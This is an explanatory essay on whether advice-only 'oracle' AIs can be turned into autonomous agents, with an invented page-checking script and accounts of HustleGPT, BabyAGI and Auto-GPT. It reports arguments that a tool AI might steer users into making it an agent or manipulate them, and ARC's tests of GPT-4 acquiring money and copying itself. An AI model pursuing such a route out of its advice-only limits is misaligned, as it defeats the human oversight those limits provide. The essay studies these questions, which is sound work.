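# Building autonomous agents with code from chat assistants, and what it shows about advice-only AI

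## What would it mean to turn an advice-only AI into an agent?

An advice-only AI answers questions and takes no actions itself. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from advanced AI, usually call such a system an oracle, a name credited to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the LessWrong reference entry *Oracle AI*. The idea appeals to them because it seems like an easy precaution. According to *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), an oracle can influence the world only through its user. This restriction, the advice-only boundary, leaves a person free to decline to act on what the oracle produces.

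An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. According to an old objection to advice-only AIs, also called oracles, limiting an AI to advice protects less than it seems to, because a user can ask it for an agent's code and then run that code. Using an advice-only AI's answers to obtain a working agent is called conversion.

For years, the objection was about machines nobody had built. Since 2023, people have used ordinary chat software to write programs that trade, send messages and operate other programs, and some writers treat this as evidence for the objection. The strength of this evidence depends on the version of the objection.

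### The machinery in plain words

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. A chat assistant is a language model that replies to typed messages. In its plain form it returns only text, so it is an advice-only AI, though a far weaker one than the superhuman oracles of the older literature. The text it returns can be a computer program, which a computer can run just as it would run one written by a person.

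An API lets a program, and not only a person, send requests to a model or another service, such as a broker or an email provider. A scaffold is an ordinary program that calls a language model repeatedly, gives it tools and memory, and carries out its outputs. Many engineers call it a "harness". In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) call it "orchestration code", and they think an agent's autonomy can be scored by reading this code, without running the agent. Their scores cover the agent's potential impact and the oversight it is under.

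In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes that an agent of this kind "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition that most people who build such systems would now recognise. The model still only returns text. Its reply names an action, the scaffold performs it and includes the result in the next request, and the cycle repeats until some stopping condition is met.

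Definitions of "agent" differ. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) calls an oracle agentic if it has access to an environment or if it directs its own work towards a goal, by breaking the goal into parts, checking partial results and deciding when to stop. By that definition, a system could be agentic without access to an environment. People have also long disputed whether any good question-answerer must have goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that it must, because picking right answers out of all possible answers is already a kind of goal-directed search. Converting an advice-only AI into an agent concerns what happens to its answers after they leave the system, however that dispute is resolved. An assistant that plans elaborately before replying is still advice-only if a person has to carry out the plan.

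### One step apart

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell distinguished tools from agents in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from superhuman AI. The passage, reproduced as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, describes each as a pair of instructions. A tool (1) calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the existing data D, and (2) summarises that calculation for the user, including the likely effects of A and of other actions that would score well. Step (1) is worded identically for an agent, but in step (2) the agent executes A.

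On this description, tools and agents share the hard part, which is finding the best action. They differ in whether the program displays the result or carries it out. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and shows the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. Karnofsky found this reassuring. In the longer extract that the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Karnofsky points out that programmers can choose the tool version of step (2) wherever step (1) is separable, and that nearly all modern software has this separation.

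If the same calculation can end in either displaying A or executing it, then someone who has an advice-only tool can also turn it into an agent by executing A instead. How much work that takes depends on what A is. Executing a driving route requires a self-driving car, while executing "send this email" requires only an email account and its API. If A is a program, a machine can already run it, so most of step (2) is copying the program to the machine.

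Karnofsky's two lines describe an agent that calculates once and acts once. In practice, an agent that pursues a goal over time has to repeat these steps, because each action gives it new data. For example, an order may go through at a worse price than expected, or a file may turn out to be missing. A converted system therefore also needs code to observe each result, add it to D and start step (1) again. That code can either handle new data by written rules or query a model again.

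Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected to a different part of the description, the word "summarises". In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) argues that the best plan for a difficult goal will involve implementing some algorithm, funding some laboratory, or quite possibly typing a particular sequence of commands. It will not read like "cure all diseases", so the person choosing between plans will depend on the AI's account of what each would do. Armstrong had superintelligent planners in mind, but people who ask for a program because they cannot write one face a smaller version of the same difficulty. They are badly placed to judge the code, even though they can decline to run it.

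Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the point in its most general form. According to *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), a summary of the chapter for a reading group, Bostrom distinguishes oracles, which answer questions, from genies, which carry out a command and then wait for the next, and sovereigns, which pursue long-range aims on their own. Each can more or less stand in for the others. For example, an oracle asked for the easiest way to get a command carried out could reply with instructions, or with source code for a genie. The three types therefore ultimately make the same things possible, but they allow different precautions, and an oracle is by far the easiest to confine.

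An advice-only AI can be misused even if it has no malice and deceives no one. Bostrom worries that an oracle working exactly as its designers intended would still give great power to whoever asks the questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) also treats the human side as a weak point, because an oracle might exploit its users' psychology, but cautiously concludes that oracles are probably safer than AIs free to act. These positions are compatible, because limiting an AI to advice gives some protection against a system that would act badly if left to itself, but much less against a person who controls it and wants it to act. Even Byrnes (2019), in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, would add a rule against building general-purpose agents.

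### Three claims that travel together

People who say that advice-only AIs turn into agents may mean that a person can get an agent by asking the AI for one, that people will want to do so, or that the AI will steer them toward it. These claims are logically independent, and evidence for one may not support another.

Whether a person can get an agent by asking an advice-only AI for one depends on how competent the AI is. A superhuman oracle could almost by definition provide one, since it would be good at writing software. Whether a chat assistant can is an open empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a thirty-line script that renames files and a program that has to make money against other traders.

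Gwern argues that people will want to turn advice-only AIs into agents, mainly because a person in the loop slows the process down. A process can go no faster than its slowest part allows, a principle engineers call Amdahl's law. If human checking takes a share h of the total time and engineers make everything else s times faster, the process takes h + (1 − h)/s of its original time, which can never fall below h. In Gwern's example, a person overseeing a high-frequency trading program accounts for half the delay, so no improvement to the program can more than double the overall speed. The person's share of the delay also grows as the program improves. If the program becomes ten times faster, the total time falls from 1 to 0.55, of which the person takes 0.5. Removing the person would then make the process another eleven times faster.

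Gwern adds that users want results more than advice. A traveller wants to be at the destination, and an investor wants the profit rather than the stock tip. People may also contribute less as their machines improve. In "advanced chess", where humans played with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games from around 2007, some as trivial as a misclick.

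In the second half of his essay, Gwern argues that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to study and how long to compute will learn better than one that cannot. This argument is about how developers will train AI, so it has little bearing on someone who asks an existing assistant for a script.

The strength of the economic pressure is debatable. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, and predicts that people will prefer them only where they are not considerably worse. Grace notes that the burden of oversight depends on how often it is needed. A daily check barely slows a system that does an enormous amount in between, whereas a person who must understand every internal decision will slow it drastically. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 16* (2014), the reading group's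 next instalment, one participant doubted that people would be the bottleneck, because they are fast at some things and early human-level AI might need so much computing power that it would be the scarce resource. This last objection is weak for chat assistants, which answer in seconds at any hour. The objection about reliability is much stronger, because a user who has to repair an agent's mistakes may prefer to have kept the approvals.

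The claim that the AI itself will steer people towards agents comes from *Tools want to become agents* (Armstrong, 2014). Despite the title, the argument doesn't assume that the AI has desires. Suppose a tool AI has to find the best plan for some goal using its controller's resources, such as energy, money and social influence. The best plans use those resources most effectively, and the controller's most effective resource is the AI itself. So for almost any goal, the top plan will be some version of "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and the more capable the AI, the better that plan scores. The conversion may not be explicit in the plan. It might happen as a side effect, or the plan might copy the AI's software into an agent design. The plan might also get people to consult the AI constantly and always follow its advice, which Armstrong regards as an indirect way of making it an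 agent.

One reader immediately objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create anything open-ended, since that would disobey the instruction to stop. The reply was that stopping after the suggestion does not limit what the suggestion contains. Another reader pointed out that Google Maps, when asked for directions to Tunbridge Wells, does not give directions to Timbuktu. A third thought that future tools would probably descend from earlier tools that had never turned themselves into agents, and that this history should carry some weight. A defender of the argument said that it plainly holds in a toy case, but granted that the real question was how far that case generalises.

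Much depends on what the system optimises. Armstrong's argument applies only to a planner that searches widely over ways of reaching a goal and includes itself among the available means. Google Maps is far from being such a planner, because it only searches over roads. A chat assistant is harder to classify. It can describe plans that involve an AI, but producing a plausible and helpful reply is a different task from ranking every feasible plan. When a user asks for a trading bot and gets one, the wish for an agent came from the user. Such cases can support the claim about asking and, if there are enough of them, the claim about demand. Supporting the claim about steering would require cases where assistants push unattended programs on people who asked for something else.

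### What counts as a conversion

A language model can contribute to an agent as its designer or as its engine. As designer, the model writes the program and need not be consulted once it runs. For example, someone might ask an assistant for a script that buys a share whenever the price falls below its ten-day average, then run the script without involving the assistant again. When the model is the engine, the running program calls the model at each step to decide what to do next. A script might, for instance, send the model a list of unfinished tasks every few seconds and carry out whichever one the reply selects. BabyAGI, a small program from 2023 that managed its own task list, used a model as its engine.

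The old argument is mostly about the designer role, in which the oracle hands over the source code of an agent. Armstrong's version leans towards the engine role, since the AI's own abilities end up inside the new system. The difference affects what a case can show, because an agent whose engine is a model behind an API requires that someone has already let programs query that model without a person reading each answer. That model had therefore stopped being advice-only before the agent started running.

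A case tests the conversion claim only if the model returned nothing but text, a person moved that text into a machine, and the resulting program then acted without anyone approving each action.

The condition about text excludes much current software. OpenAI's "ChatGPT agent", which Willison describes as a browser automation system, can open a real web browser and operate pages directly, so anything it accomplishes is the work of an agent that its maker supplied. Coding tools that write a program and then run it themselves are also excluded. They may be better at building agents than any chat assistant, but no one has to carry the code across the boundary. The person in the middle condition can do very little, perhaps only copy and paste, and still satisfy it, because the boundary is that person's freedom not to paste.

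Software can act without approval and still not be an agent in the full sense. Much of what people get from chat assistants is a fixed program, which runs unattended by written rules and has no language model inside it. Readers of Armstrong's 2014 post argued about this kind of software. One had offered a high-frequency trading system only as an example of a tool trusted to run without further human intervention, and another thought it was no more an agent than a shotgun rigged to fire when a door opens. Grace calls such programs "autonomous tools" and thinks them plausible only for a limited range of tasks, where the designer can supply nearly all the direction in advance. A fixed program from a chat assistant does cross the advice-only boundary, and it can lose money overnight. But a program that works out its next move from what it finds is stronger evidence that one can get an *agent*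 by asking.

Approval also comes in degrees. A program that drafts emails and waits for a click before sending each one fails the test, but would pass if it sent them without waiting. A program also passes if a person watches it and can switch it off but doesn't approve each action. If a user clicks "yes" to everything without reading, the program still fails because a person formally approved each action, although it is hard to say how much control that approval gave the user.

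## How does a chat reply become a program that acts on its own?

A program that sends an email without waiting for a click is about the smallest that can pass that test. In an invented example where every step is routine, a swimmer wants to know when the local pool changes the timetable on its ordinary public web page. The swimmer owns a laptop, has never programmed, and uses a chat assistant that returns only text.

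### From the request to the first unattended run

The swimmer asks, in ordinary words, for a program that checks the page every hour and sends an email when the text changes. The reply contains code in Python, a widely used programming language, and a command for installing a library, which is a package of ready-made code (here, for downloading web pages). It also explains where to save the file and how to start it. In outline, the program looks like this:

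```
 1  PAGE = address of the pool's timetable
 2  ME = the swimmer's email address
 3  PASSWORD = read from a private file
 4
 5  to notify(message):
 6      log in to the mail server with PASSWORD
 7      send message to ME
 8
 9  each hour, when the scheduler starts the program:
10      new = text of download(PAGE)
11      old = saved copy of the page, if there is one
12      if old exists and new differs from old:
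13          notify("The timetable changed: " + new)
14      save new as the saved copy
```

Line 12 contains the program's only decision, and it follows a fixed rule: any difference triggers an email.

So far nothing has changed outside the conversation. The swimmer then installs the library, pastes the code into a file and runs it. The program stops immediately with an error because the library has no function with the name the code uses for downloading. The swimmer cannot interpret the error message, but pastes all of it into the chat. The assistant explains that a newer release of the library renamed the function and provides a corrected program, which the swimmer pastes over the old one.

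The program also needs a password to send email. Many mail providers refuse a person's ordinary password when a program uses it, and issue a separate one for programs. The assistant can describe the menu for creating this password, but only the account's owner can log in and create it. The swimmer saves the new password in the private file, runs the program again and sees no error.

So far, the program runs only when the swimmer starts it. The last step is to have it started by a scheduler, a part of the operating system that starts programs at set times. On a Mac or a Linux machine, this takes one pasted line beginning `0 * * * *`, which means "at minute 0 of every hour". At three the next morning, the scheduler starts the program, which downloads the page, finds no difference and stops. Some days later, the pool cancels a session. The program still only follows fixed instructions, but it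 sends the email while the swimmer is asleep, without anyone approving it.

### Pasting, running and reporting back

Most of the swimmer's effort went into a short cycle of pasting the code, running it and reporting what went wrong. In early 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for programming by conversation, often without reading the code. *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (2025) quotes him on how he handles error messages: "I just copy paste them in with no comment, usually that fixes it". In *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 266 academic and informal sources on the practice. Of those that describe how people work, 57% report the same cycle of pasting, running and reporting, more than any other pattern. Few of the sources tested how well it works.

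The cycle suits beginners because they don't have to describe the fault themselves. *IntelliExplain* (2024) found that people who were not professional programmers struggled to tell a chat model accurately what was wrong with its code. An error message is usually more precise than anything they could write, and they can copy it without understanding it. Newer assistants may also be better at working from a user's own description of a fault. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a non-programmer who built an app for managing school trips and corrected its bugs by conversation, entirely in Romanian. However, she was already experienced at conversing with an assistant, having taken a Google course and made more than 20 other things with the company's AI.

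*Developer-LLM Conversations* (Zhong, Zou and Adams, 2025) analysed 587,568 coding conversations held with ChatGPT models between April 2023 and July 2025, and found that 81% consisted of one message and one reply. Conversations about automating Excel averaged 2.9 exchanges, and those about automating business tools with AI averaged 3.4. A conversation that ends after one reply may mean that the code worked or that the user gave up. The researchers also sampled 383 cases in which a syntax error disappeared from one reply to the next. The most common type of user message between the two replies, found in 23% of cases, pointed out the mistake and asked for a fix. Because the sample contains only successful repairs, it cannot show how often such a message works.

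In *Beyond BeautifulSoup*, Bhardwaj, Diwan and Wang (2026) ran a test much closer to the swimmer's case. They asked a model for scripts that extract text from web pages, using basic prompts like those they expected laypeople to write. On simple public pages, scripts built on one common library returned complete and correct output in 93% of runs, and scripts built on another did so in 82%. Reaching those results took two to four attempts. On public news pages with a more tangled structure, success fell to 80% and 20%, respectively. Real beginners might have done worse than the researchers imitating them, but the models used are also now well out of date.

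The cycle of prompting and patching sometimes fails to converge. Of the 96 sources in Siddeeq and colleagues' review that discuss how sessions unfold, 49 report this. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites an observed user who pasted in 31 error messages in a row. Repeated rounds can also make the code worse. Zhong and colleagues examined conversations where people worked on the same Python program for at least five exchanges. They found undefined variables, which are names the code uses without giving them a value, in 23.5% of programs at the first reply and 32.8% at the fifth.

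### Putting a model inside the program

The swimmer's program reacts to any difference in the text, including a new holiday banner. To make it decide what matters, the swimmer can ask the assistant to replace lines 12 to 14 with these:

```
12      notes = [GOAL, old, new]
13      repeat up to 5 times:
14          reply = ask_model(notes)
15          if reply is "finished": stop repeating
16          result = carry_out(reply)
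17          add reply and result to notes
18      save new as the saved copy
```

GOAL is a sentence such as "tell me if the Tuesday evening session changes, and ignore everything else". Line 14 sends the notes to a language model through an API and receives the name of an action, and line 16 performs that action. These lines replace the fixed rule in the original checker. The model designed both checkers, but in this one it also chooses the action while the program runs.

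Suppose the pool moves its timetable to a new page and leaves a link behind. The fixed checker sends one email about the change and then keeps checking the old page indefinitely. In the model-driven checker, the model can reply with a request to download the linked page, even though nobody wrote a rule for moved pages. The program fetches the page, adds its text to the notes and calls the model again, and the next reply may be an email about Tuesday.

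Line 17 is necessary because the model retains nothing between calls. In *You Should Write An Agent* (2025), the programmer Thomas Ptacek calls the model a "stateless black box" and shows that even a chat requires resending the whole conversation with every call. His chat program is 15 lines long, and adding a tool makes it an agent. Willison (2025) compares such a loop to "hello world", the usual first exercise for new programmers.

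Professional scaffolds are far longer, but many have the same core. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that eight run on this kind of plain loop. In nine, the model chooses which tool to use next. BabyAGI was an early program with a similar loop. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, count tools, memory and permission boundaries among the parts of a scaffold, and the swimmer's program has a small version of each. The notes are its memory, and `carry_out` contains its tools and its limits. If that function accepts only "send me an email" and "download a page", the model can do nothing else, whatever it replies. If it also accepts "run any command", the same loop can do anything the swimmer's account is allowed to do.

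The extra flexibility makes the program slower and more expensive to run. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests on simple pages, finished scripts took less than two seconds, while ready-made AI agents doing the same job took 10 to 20. The fixed checker is probably better for a page whose layout rarely changes.

### Who supplies what, and how often

| Stage | The model supplies | The person supplies |
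|---|---|---|
| Request | Nothing | The goal |
| First reply | Code and instructions | Nothing |
| First run | Nothing | A machine, and the decision to run the code |
| Repair | An explanation and corrected code | The error message |
| Email access | Directions to the right menu | The account and its password |
| Unattended running | The line for the scheduler | Electricity, a connection, and the decision to leave the program on |
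| Model-driven version only | A choice of action at each step | An API key and payment for each call |

Everything in the middle column is text. Apart from the goal and the error message, everything in the right-hand column is property, access or consent. The person contributes hardly any programming knowledge, though someone must still be able to open a file and type a command.

If there are no errors, a person needs seven actions to set up the fixed checker: send the request, install the library, save the code, create the mail password, store it, run the program once and set the scheduler. Each repair adds three more, because the person has to paste the error, replace the code and run it again. The total for r repairs is 7 + 3r, or 10 in the swimmer's case. Even the user who pasted 31 error messages would have needed only 100 actions by this count. The model-driven checker adds three actions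 to the total: setting up payment, creating an API key and storing it.

After launch, the program checks the page 24 times a day, or 8,760 times a year, without any human action. By the end of the first year, the swimmer has performed ten actions, while someone without a program would have had to check the page 8,760 times. The swimmer may occasionally have to repair the program, which takes three actions each time, but the number of repairs depends on how often something breaks, not on how often the program acts.

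### Where the process fails

Assistants write code from what they learned in training, but libraries change afterwards. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1,000 questions from a programming forum and told them to state a release number for each library they used. The models favoured releases 9 to 31 months older than their training cutoffs. Depending on the model, only 20% to 63% of the resulting programs installed and passed an automatic compatibility check. Requiring release numbers made the problem worse than it usually is. When the researchers asked for an ordinary list of required libraries, GPT-5.4 gave release numbers for about 6% of them, and an installer without a number normally fetches a recent release.

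The swimmer's error came from the opposite mismatch, in which code written for an older version of a library runs with a newer one. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 270 functions that had changed or appeared after training. Among programs that tried to use the updated function, 43% ran when the model had a short note about the change, and 66% ran when it also had the full documentation. These were older and mostly small models, so current assistants probably do better. Still, a beginner stuck on such an error has good reason to paste in the library's documentation along with the error message.

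Models also invent functions, and sometimes whole packages. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) collected 199,840 replies from five recent models and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. But *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) found a rate near zero on realistic tasks with well-known libraries. A page checker needs only well-known libraries, so the lower figure is the better guide here. An invented package usually causes an installation error, which the cycle can repair. It is dangerous if somebody has registered the invented name and put malicious code behind it. Churilov found that people had registered about 1% of the invented names within six months, though most of those registrations may not be malicious.

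Missing permissions often become apparent only at the last step, when a scheduler starts the program. A program that works when its owner starts it can then fail, because the scheduler may run it from another folder or without access to the password file. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes similar faults in a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs. In one case, malformed characters made a standard text tool abort on the Mac where the system ran, although the Linux development environment was more tolerant of them. The fault stopped the system's monitoring script for seven days.

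Silent errors are the hardest to repair because they produce no error message to paste back into the chat. *When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (2025) reports generated scripts that printed a success message but never saved their output. The swimmer's checker has a similar weakness. Its first clean run had no older copy to compare, so it never reached line 13 and never tried the mail password. If the swimmer mistyped that password, the program will run for weeks without an error and then fail when the timetable changes. The swimmer will receive no email, just as if the timetable had not changed. The swimmer could expose the mistake by altering the saved copy by hand and running the program again, but only if they know to try it.

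Such checks found 23 failures in *FlowCheck* (2026), for which researchers had three AI systems build and then modify four small web applications, and compared the results by hand with expectations they had written beforehand. Every application and every system had at least one failure. Beginners are less likely to check, since *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) found that non-developers more often leave the code entirely to the AI.

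In Wu's system, 22 silent incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the output eventually caught about 70% of the failures. Wu selected the incidents because they had been silent, so these figures don't measure how often scheduled jobs fail. The system had more than 4,000 automated tests, so the incidents do show that such tests can miss failures for a long time.

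A model inside the program can make silent errors worse. In one of Wu's incidents, a website's error page got into the stored data, and the model turned it into a confident report of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). If the pool's site fails one night, the fixed checker will email the swimmer a page of obvious error text, while the model-driven checker might report that the pool has closed.

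### If the model can be reached only by typing

The fixed checker would work just as well if the assistant had no API, because it never contacts the model after launch, and a person can carry the request, the code and the repairs through a chat window. An API makes automatic repair possible. *LLM-assisted Agentic Edge Intelligence Framework* (2026) describes a system in which a program runs newly generated code and sends any error back to the model, at most twice, before a scheduler takes over the scripts that work. Without an API, a person has to notice each failure and paste the error into the chat.

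The model-driven checker stops at line 14. To keep it going, the swimmer would have to copy the notes into the chat every hour and copy the reply back to the machine, at least 17,520 transfers a year. The system would then be advice-only again. A program could do the copying instead, but it would be using the chat page as a makeshift API.

The line can also call a different model. An assistant available only through chat can write the whole loop, and the swimmer can connect that loop to any other model with an API, perhaps a weaker one. The weaker model would then choose the actions inside a program that the stronger one designed.

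## Which autonomous agents did people build with chat models, and who wrote the code?

Usually only the builder saw who wrote an agent's code, so readers have to rely on the builder's account. That account is fairly good evidence if the builder posted at the time that a model wrote the program and said how many prompts it took. General remarks about how the builder likes to work are weaker evidence. An announcement that an agent can write code is weaker still, because it describes what the program does when it runs, not who wrote it.

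### Taking orders from a chatbot

The best-known agents of 2023 grew out of an experiment in which a person agreed to act for a chat model. On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall told the model that it was "HustleGPT", an entrepreneurial AI. Its task was to turn $100 into as much money as possible, as quickly as possible, without doing anything illegal. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they’re using it*, reproduces the whole prompt, in which Fall offers to act as the model's "liaison" with the physical world and promises to do everything it says except manual labour.

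GPT-4 proposed a website that would earn commissions by recommending eco-friendly products. It found the domain name greengadgetguru.com, which Fall bought for less than $10. According to The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT*, GPT-4 also supplied prompts for an image generator. Fall posted each step on Twitter and went from fewer than 4,000 followers to more than 96,000 within weeks. Other people started businesses in the same way and listed their attempts on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and a backlash soon followed.

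Fall told Mercury, a company that provides banking services to startups, that he and a friend had first tried to make the chatbot "go rogue" by describing it as a ruthless robot with no moral compass. The chatbot refused, and he then decided to give it $100 and follow its instructions with as little interference as he could.

HustleGPT did not convert GPT-4 from an adviser into an agent, because Fall carried out every step and could have refused any of them. GPT-4 still only gave advice, but that limit restrained very little once Fall had promised to obey. In Armstrong's indirect route to an agent, the AI's plan leads people to follow its advice constantly, whereas Fall volunteered to do so before GPT-4 had replied.

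### BabyAGI

Yohei Nakajima, a partner in a small venture capital firm, watched these experiments and wanted to join in, but thought he was too busy. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*, a podcast interview from late 2023, he recalls noticing that people were doing what ChatGPT told them. He wondered whether one could "just remove the person from that equation", and challenged himself to prototype an autonomous startup founder in a weekend.

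Nakajima's motive was almost exactly the one Gwern had predicted. He was the slow part of the process and did not want to spend his time in that role. This is one man's account of one project, but it supports the claim that people will want to turn advice-only AIs into agents. It does not show that an AI will steer them towards doing so.

Nakajima based the program on his own working day. He starts at the top of a task list, adds tasks as others are finished, and occasionally puts the list in a new order. In outline, the program does the same:

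```
 1  tasks = ["make a to-do list"]
 2  repeat forever:
 3      task = remove the first item from tasks
 4      result = ask_model("do this task", OBJECTIVE, task)
 5      new = ask_model("what else needs doing?", OBJECTIVE, result, tasks)
 6      add new to tasks
 7      tasks = ask_model("put these in the best order", OBJECTIVE, tasks)
```

Lines 4, 5 and 7 each send a prompt to a language model through an API. All of the agent's intelligence comes from those three prompts, and the other lines just manage the task list. Nakajima also stored earlier tasks in Pinecone, a database that can find entries with similar meanings. The program could then look up related tasks when it made new ones, which kept it from repeating itself, at least at first. The program was 105 lines long.

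Line 2 has no stopping condition. Nakajima posted a video, remarking that the program just kept going once he pressed start, and it quickly drew about a million views. When asked to build a mobile health company, the program worked through a business model, fundraising, hiring and competitors. People wanted to know whether it could do more than found startups, so he gave it other objectives. One was to make as many paper clips as possible, a standard AI safety example of a harmless-sounding goal that a powerful machine might pursue to disastrous lengths. The program's first task was to create safety protocols, and Yudkowsky shared the result, remarking that this compared well with most big AI companies.

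In a Twitter thread of 29 March 2023, Nakajima wrote that GPT-4 had generated BabyAGI's code from his prompts. He estimated that he used about 50 prompts over two days, including those in which he gave it documentation or error codes. That is roughly one prompt for every two lines of the finished program. Like the swimmer, he repeatedly pasted the code, ran it and reported back, but his program needed far more repairs.

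Nakajima's thread is the best evidence of who wrote the code for any of the famous agents. He posted it within days of the work and in some detail, and his later description of how he codes agrees with it. The thread is more reliable than the later interview, where he says he thinks he built BabyAGI before GPT-4 came out, even though HustleGPT, which gave him the idea, already ran on GPT-4. But the thread is still his own account, and a builder showing off a new model has some reason to give it generous credit.

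Nakajima was also much better prepared than the swimmer. His father, an engineer, bought him books, and he began playing with code in high school. He later spent a Christmas break learning Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, and wrote spreadsheet scripts at two employers to automate data entry. In 2020 he started to code a customer database for his own fund, then decided this was a poor use of a fund manager's time. But according to the notice on a later BabyAGI release, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, he "has never held a job as a developer". When volunteers submitted improvements to BabyAGI, he did not understand their code. He could probably have written 105 lines himself, slowly, so GPT-4 may have saved him time more than it gave him an ability he lacked.

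Nakajima also supplied the design, a task list that a model works through, extends and reorders, and GPT-4 turned it into Python. BabyAGI shows that a chat assistant in early 2023 could write a working, though very simple, agent loop for someone who could already describe one. This is weaker than the old argument, in which the user asks for an agent and the oracle works out what the agent should be. GPT-4 was probably not copying a known example, since its training data mostly ended in 2021, before such programs were common.

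### A planner with nothing to carry out its plans

The swimmer's model-driven checker passed each reply to a function, `carry_out`, that executed the instructions in the reply. The original BabyAGI had no such function. In line 4 the model responds to a task by writing a reply, and the program stores the reply and moves on. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, opens by describing software that can run a content marketing business, but later reports that Nakajima's original version did not execute its responses. BabyAGI therefore passes the first two parts of the test for a conversion, because GPT-4 returned only text and a person moved that text into a machine. It fails the last part because the resulting program only wrote more text, even in the paper-clip run.

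LangChain's *BabyAGI* documents a version of BabyAGI made by the developers of LangChain, a software library for connecting language models to other programs. They first ran it without tools and asked for a weather report for San Francisco. After one task, the agent's task list had grown to 11 items, including forecasts for the next month and the next three months. When told to check the current temperature, the model replied that it would do so using an online weather service. When told to check the ultraviolet index, it reported a value of 5, although it had no way of looking anything up.

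The developers then added a search tool, which let the program act in a limited way by sending queries to a search engine without anyone approving them. Its reply to the first task was a short weather report, which was all they had asked for, but it continued until it reached the developers' limit of ten tasks. It looked up wind speeds and forecasts, some of which were usable. It gave the average wind for the past month as 3.2 metres per second and, five tasks later, as 2.7. It had no tool for drawing graphs, so when the task was to create one, it returned a phrase describing a graph and crossed the task off.

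With search attached, BabyAGI meets the last part of the test. GPT-4 wrote the loop, by Nakajima's account, but a team of professional developers wrote the version that acts, and nothing suggests that a chat assistant wrote it for them. Kahn reports that other developers were doing the same within about two weeks of the thread. Some posted videos of an automated search for sales prospects, and several used agents of this type to write and test software.

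An agent running unattended spends money without anyone checking. BabyAGI, for example, makes three paid requests for every task it finishes, and it doesn't run out of tasks. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that the most immediate risk was accidentally running up a large bill.

### Auto-GPT, and a loop that OpenAI had already reported

Auto-GPT became famous in the same weeks, and people often mention it together with BabyAGI, but the evidence about its code points the other way. Its author, Toran Bruce Richards, also began by copying Fall. Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT* reproduces his posts of 16 March 2023, which announce an experiment called EntrepreneurGPT. Richards promised to carry out only very simple tasks for the model and wrote, "I will simply be its body," so at that point his project also needed a person to act for the model. The same posts link to a public copy of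 the code, although Kahn dates the upload to 30 March, two weeks later. Richards posted a demonstration that day, and the project became popular a few days later.

Richards named a second inspiration, the tests from GPT-4's risk assessment. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report from March 2023, describes them. Researchers from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, placed early versions of GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether such a program, given a little money and access to a cloud computer, could earn more money and set up more copies of itself. In these preliminary trials, it was ineffective at this. The researchers provided the loop and GPT-4 ran inside it, so the trials didn't test whether GPT-4 could have designed the loop. The basic design was public from the day GPT-4 came out.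 Nakajima himself says that BabyAGI was the first popular agent of its kind, but not strictly the first.

Auto-GPT's publicity probably contributed to the belief that GPT-4 wrote it. On 1 April, in a post that Gizmodo reproduces, Richards announced that Auto-GPT could now write its own code using GPT-4 and run it, which would let it "recursively debug, develop and self-improve". He was describing a feature of the running program, which could write scripts even if a person had written the program itself.

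In OpenUK's *A Fireside Chat* (2024), Richards describes building Auto-GPT by treating each of the model's outputs as something like a single thought and chaining these together with traditional programming techniques, especially ones used in games. He had studied games development at university and then run a small business that built simulations for clients, including defence contractors. When the interviewer suggested that he had created Auto-GPT in a month, Richards thought this unfair, since it was the culmination of many projects over a long period. He may well have had help from GPT-4, as many programmers did by then, but nothing he has said indicates that it wrote the program.

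Unlike BabyAGI, Auto-GPT could carry out its own decisions. Richards says that it acts with the user's express authorisation, and by default it waited for a person to confirm each action. The instructions also described a "continuous mode", which removed the confirmations. In that mode Auto-GPT was fully an agent, regardless of how well it completed tasks, but it isn't evidence about what a chat assistant can write.

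### From BabyAGI to a program that writes its own tools

Nakajima found other people's additions to BabyAGI hard to read, so he went back to modifying his own file, naming each new version after an animal. By late 2023 he had reached BabyFoxAGI. He told The Cognitive Revolution that his agent could now search the web, Crunchbase (a database of companies) and his own records. He could ask it to find people living in San Diego, research what they were working on and write a report.

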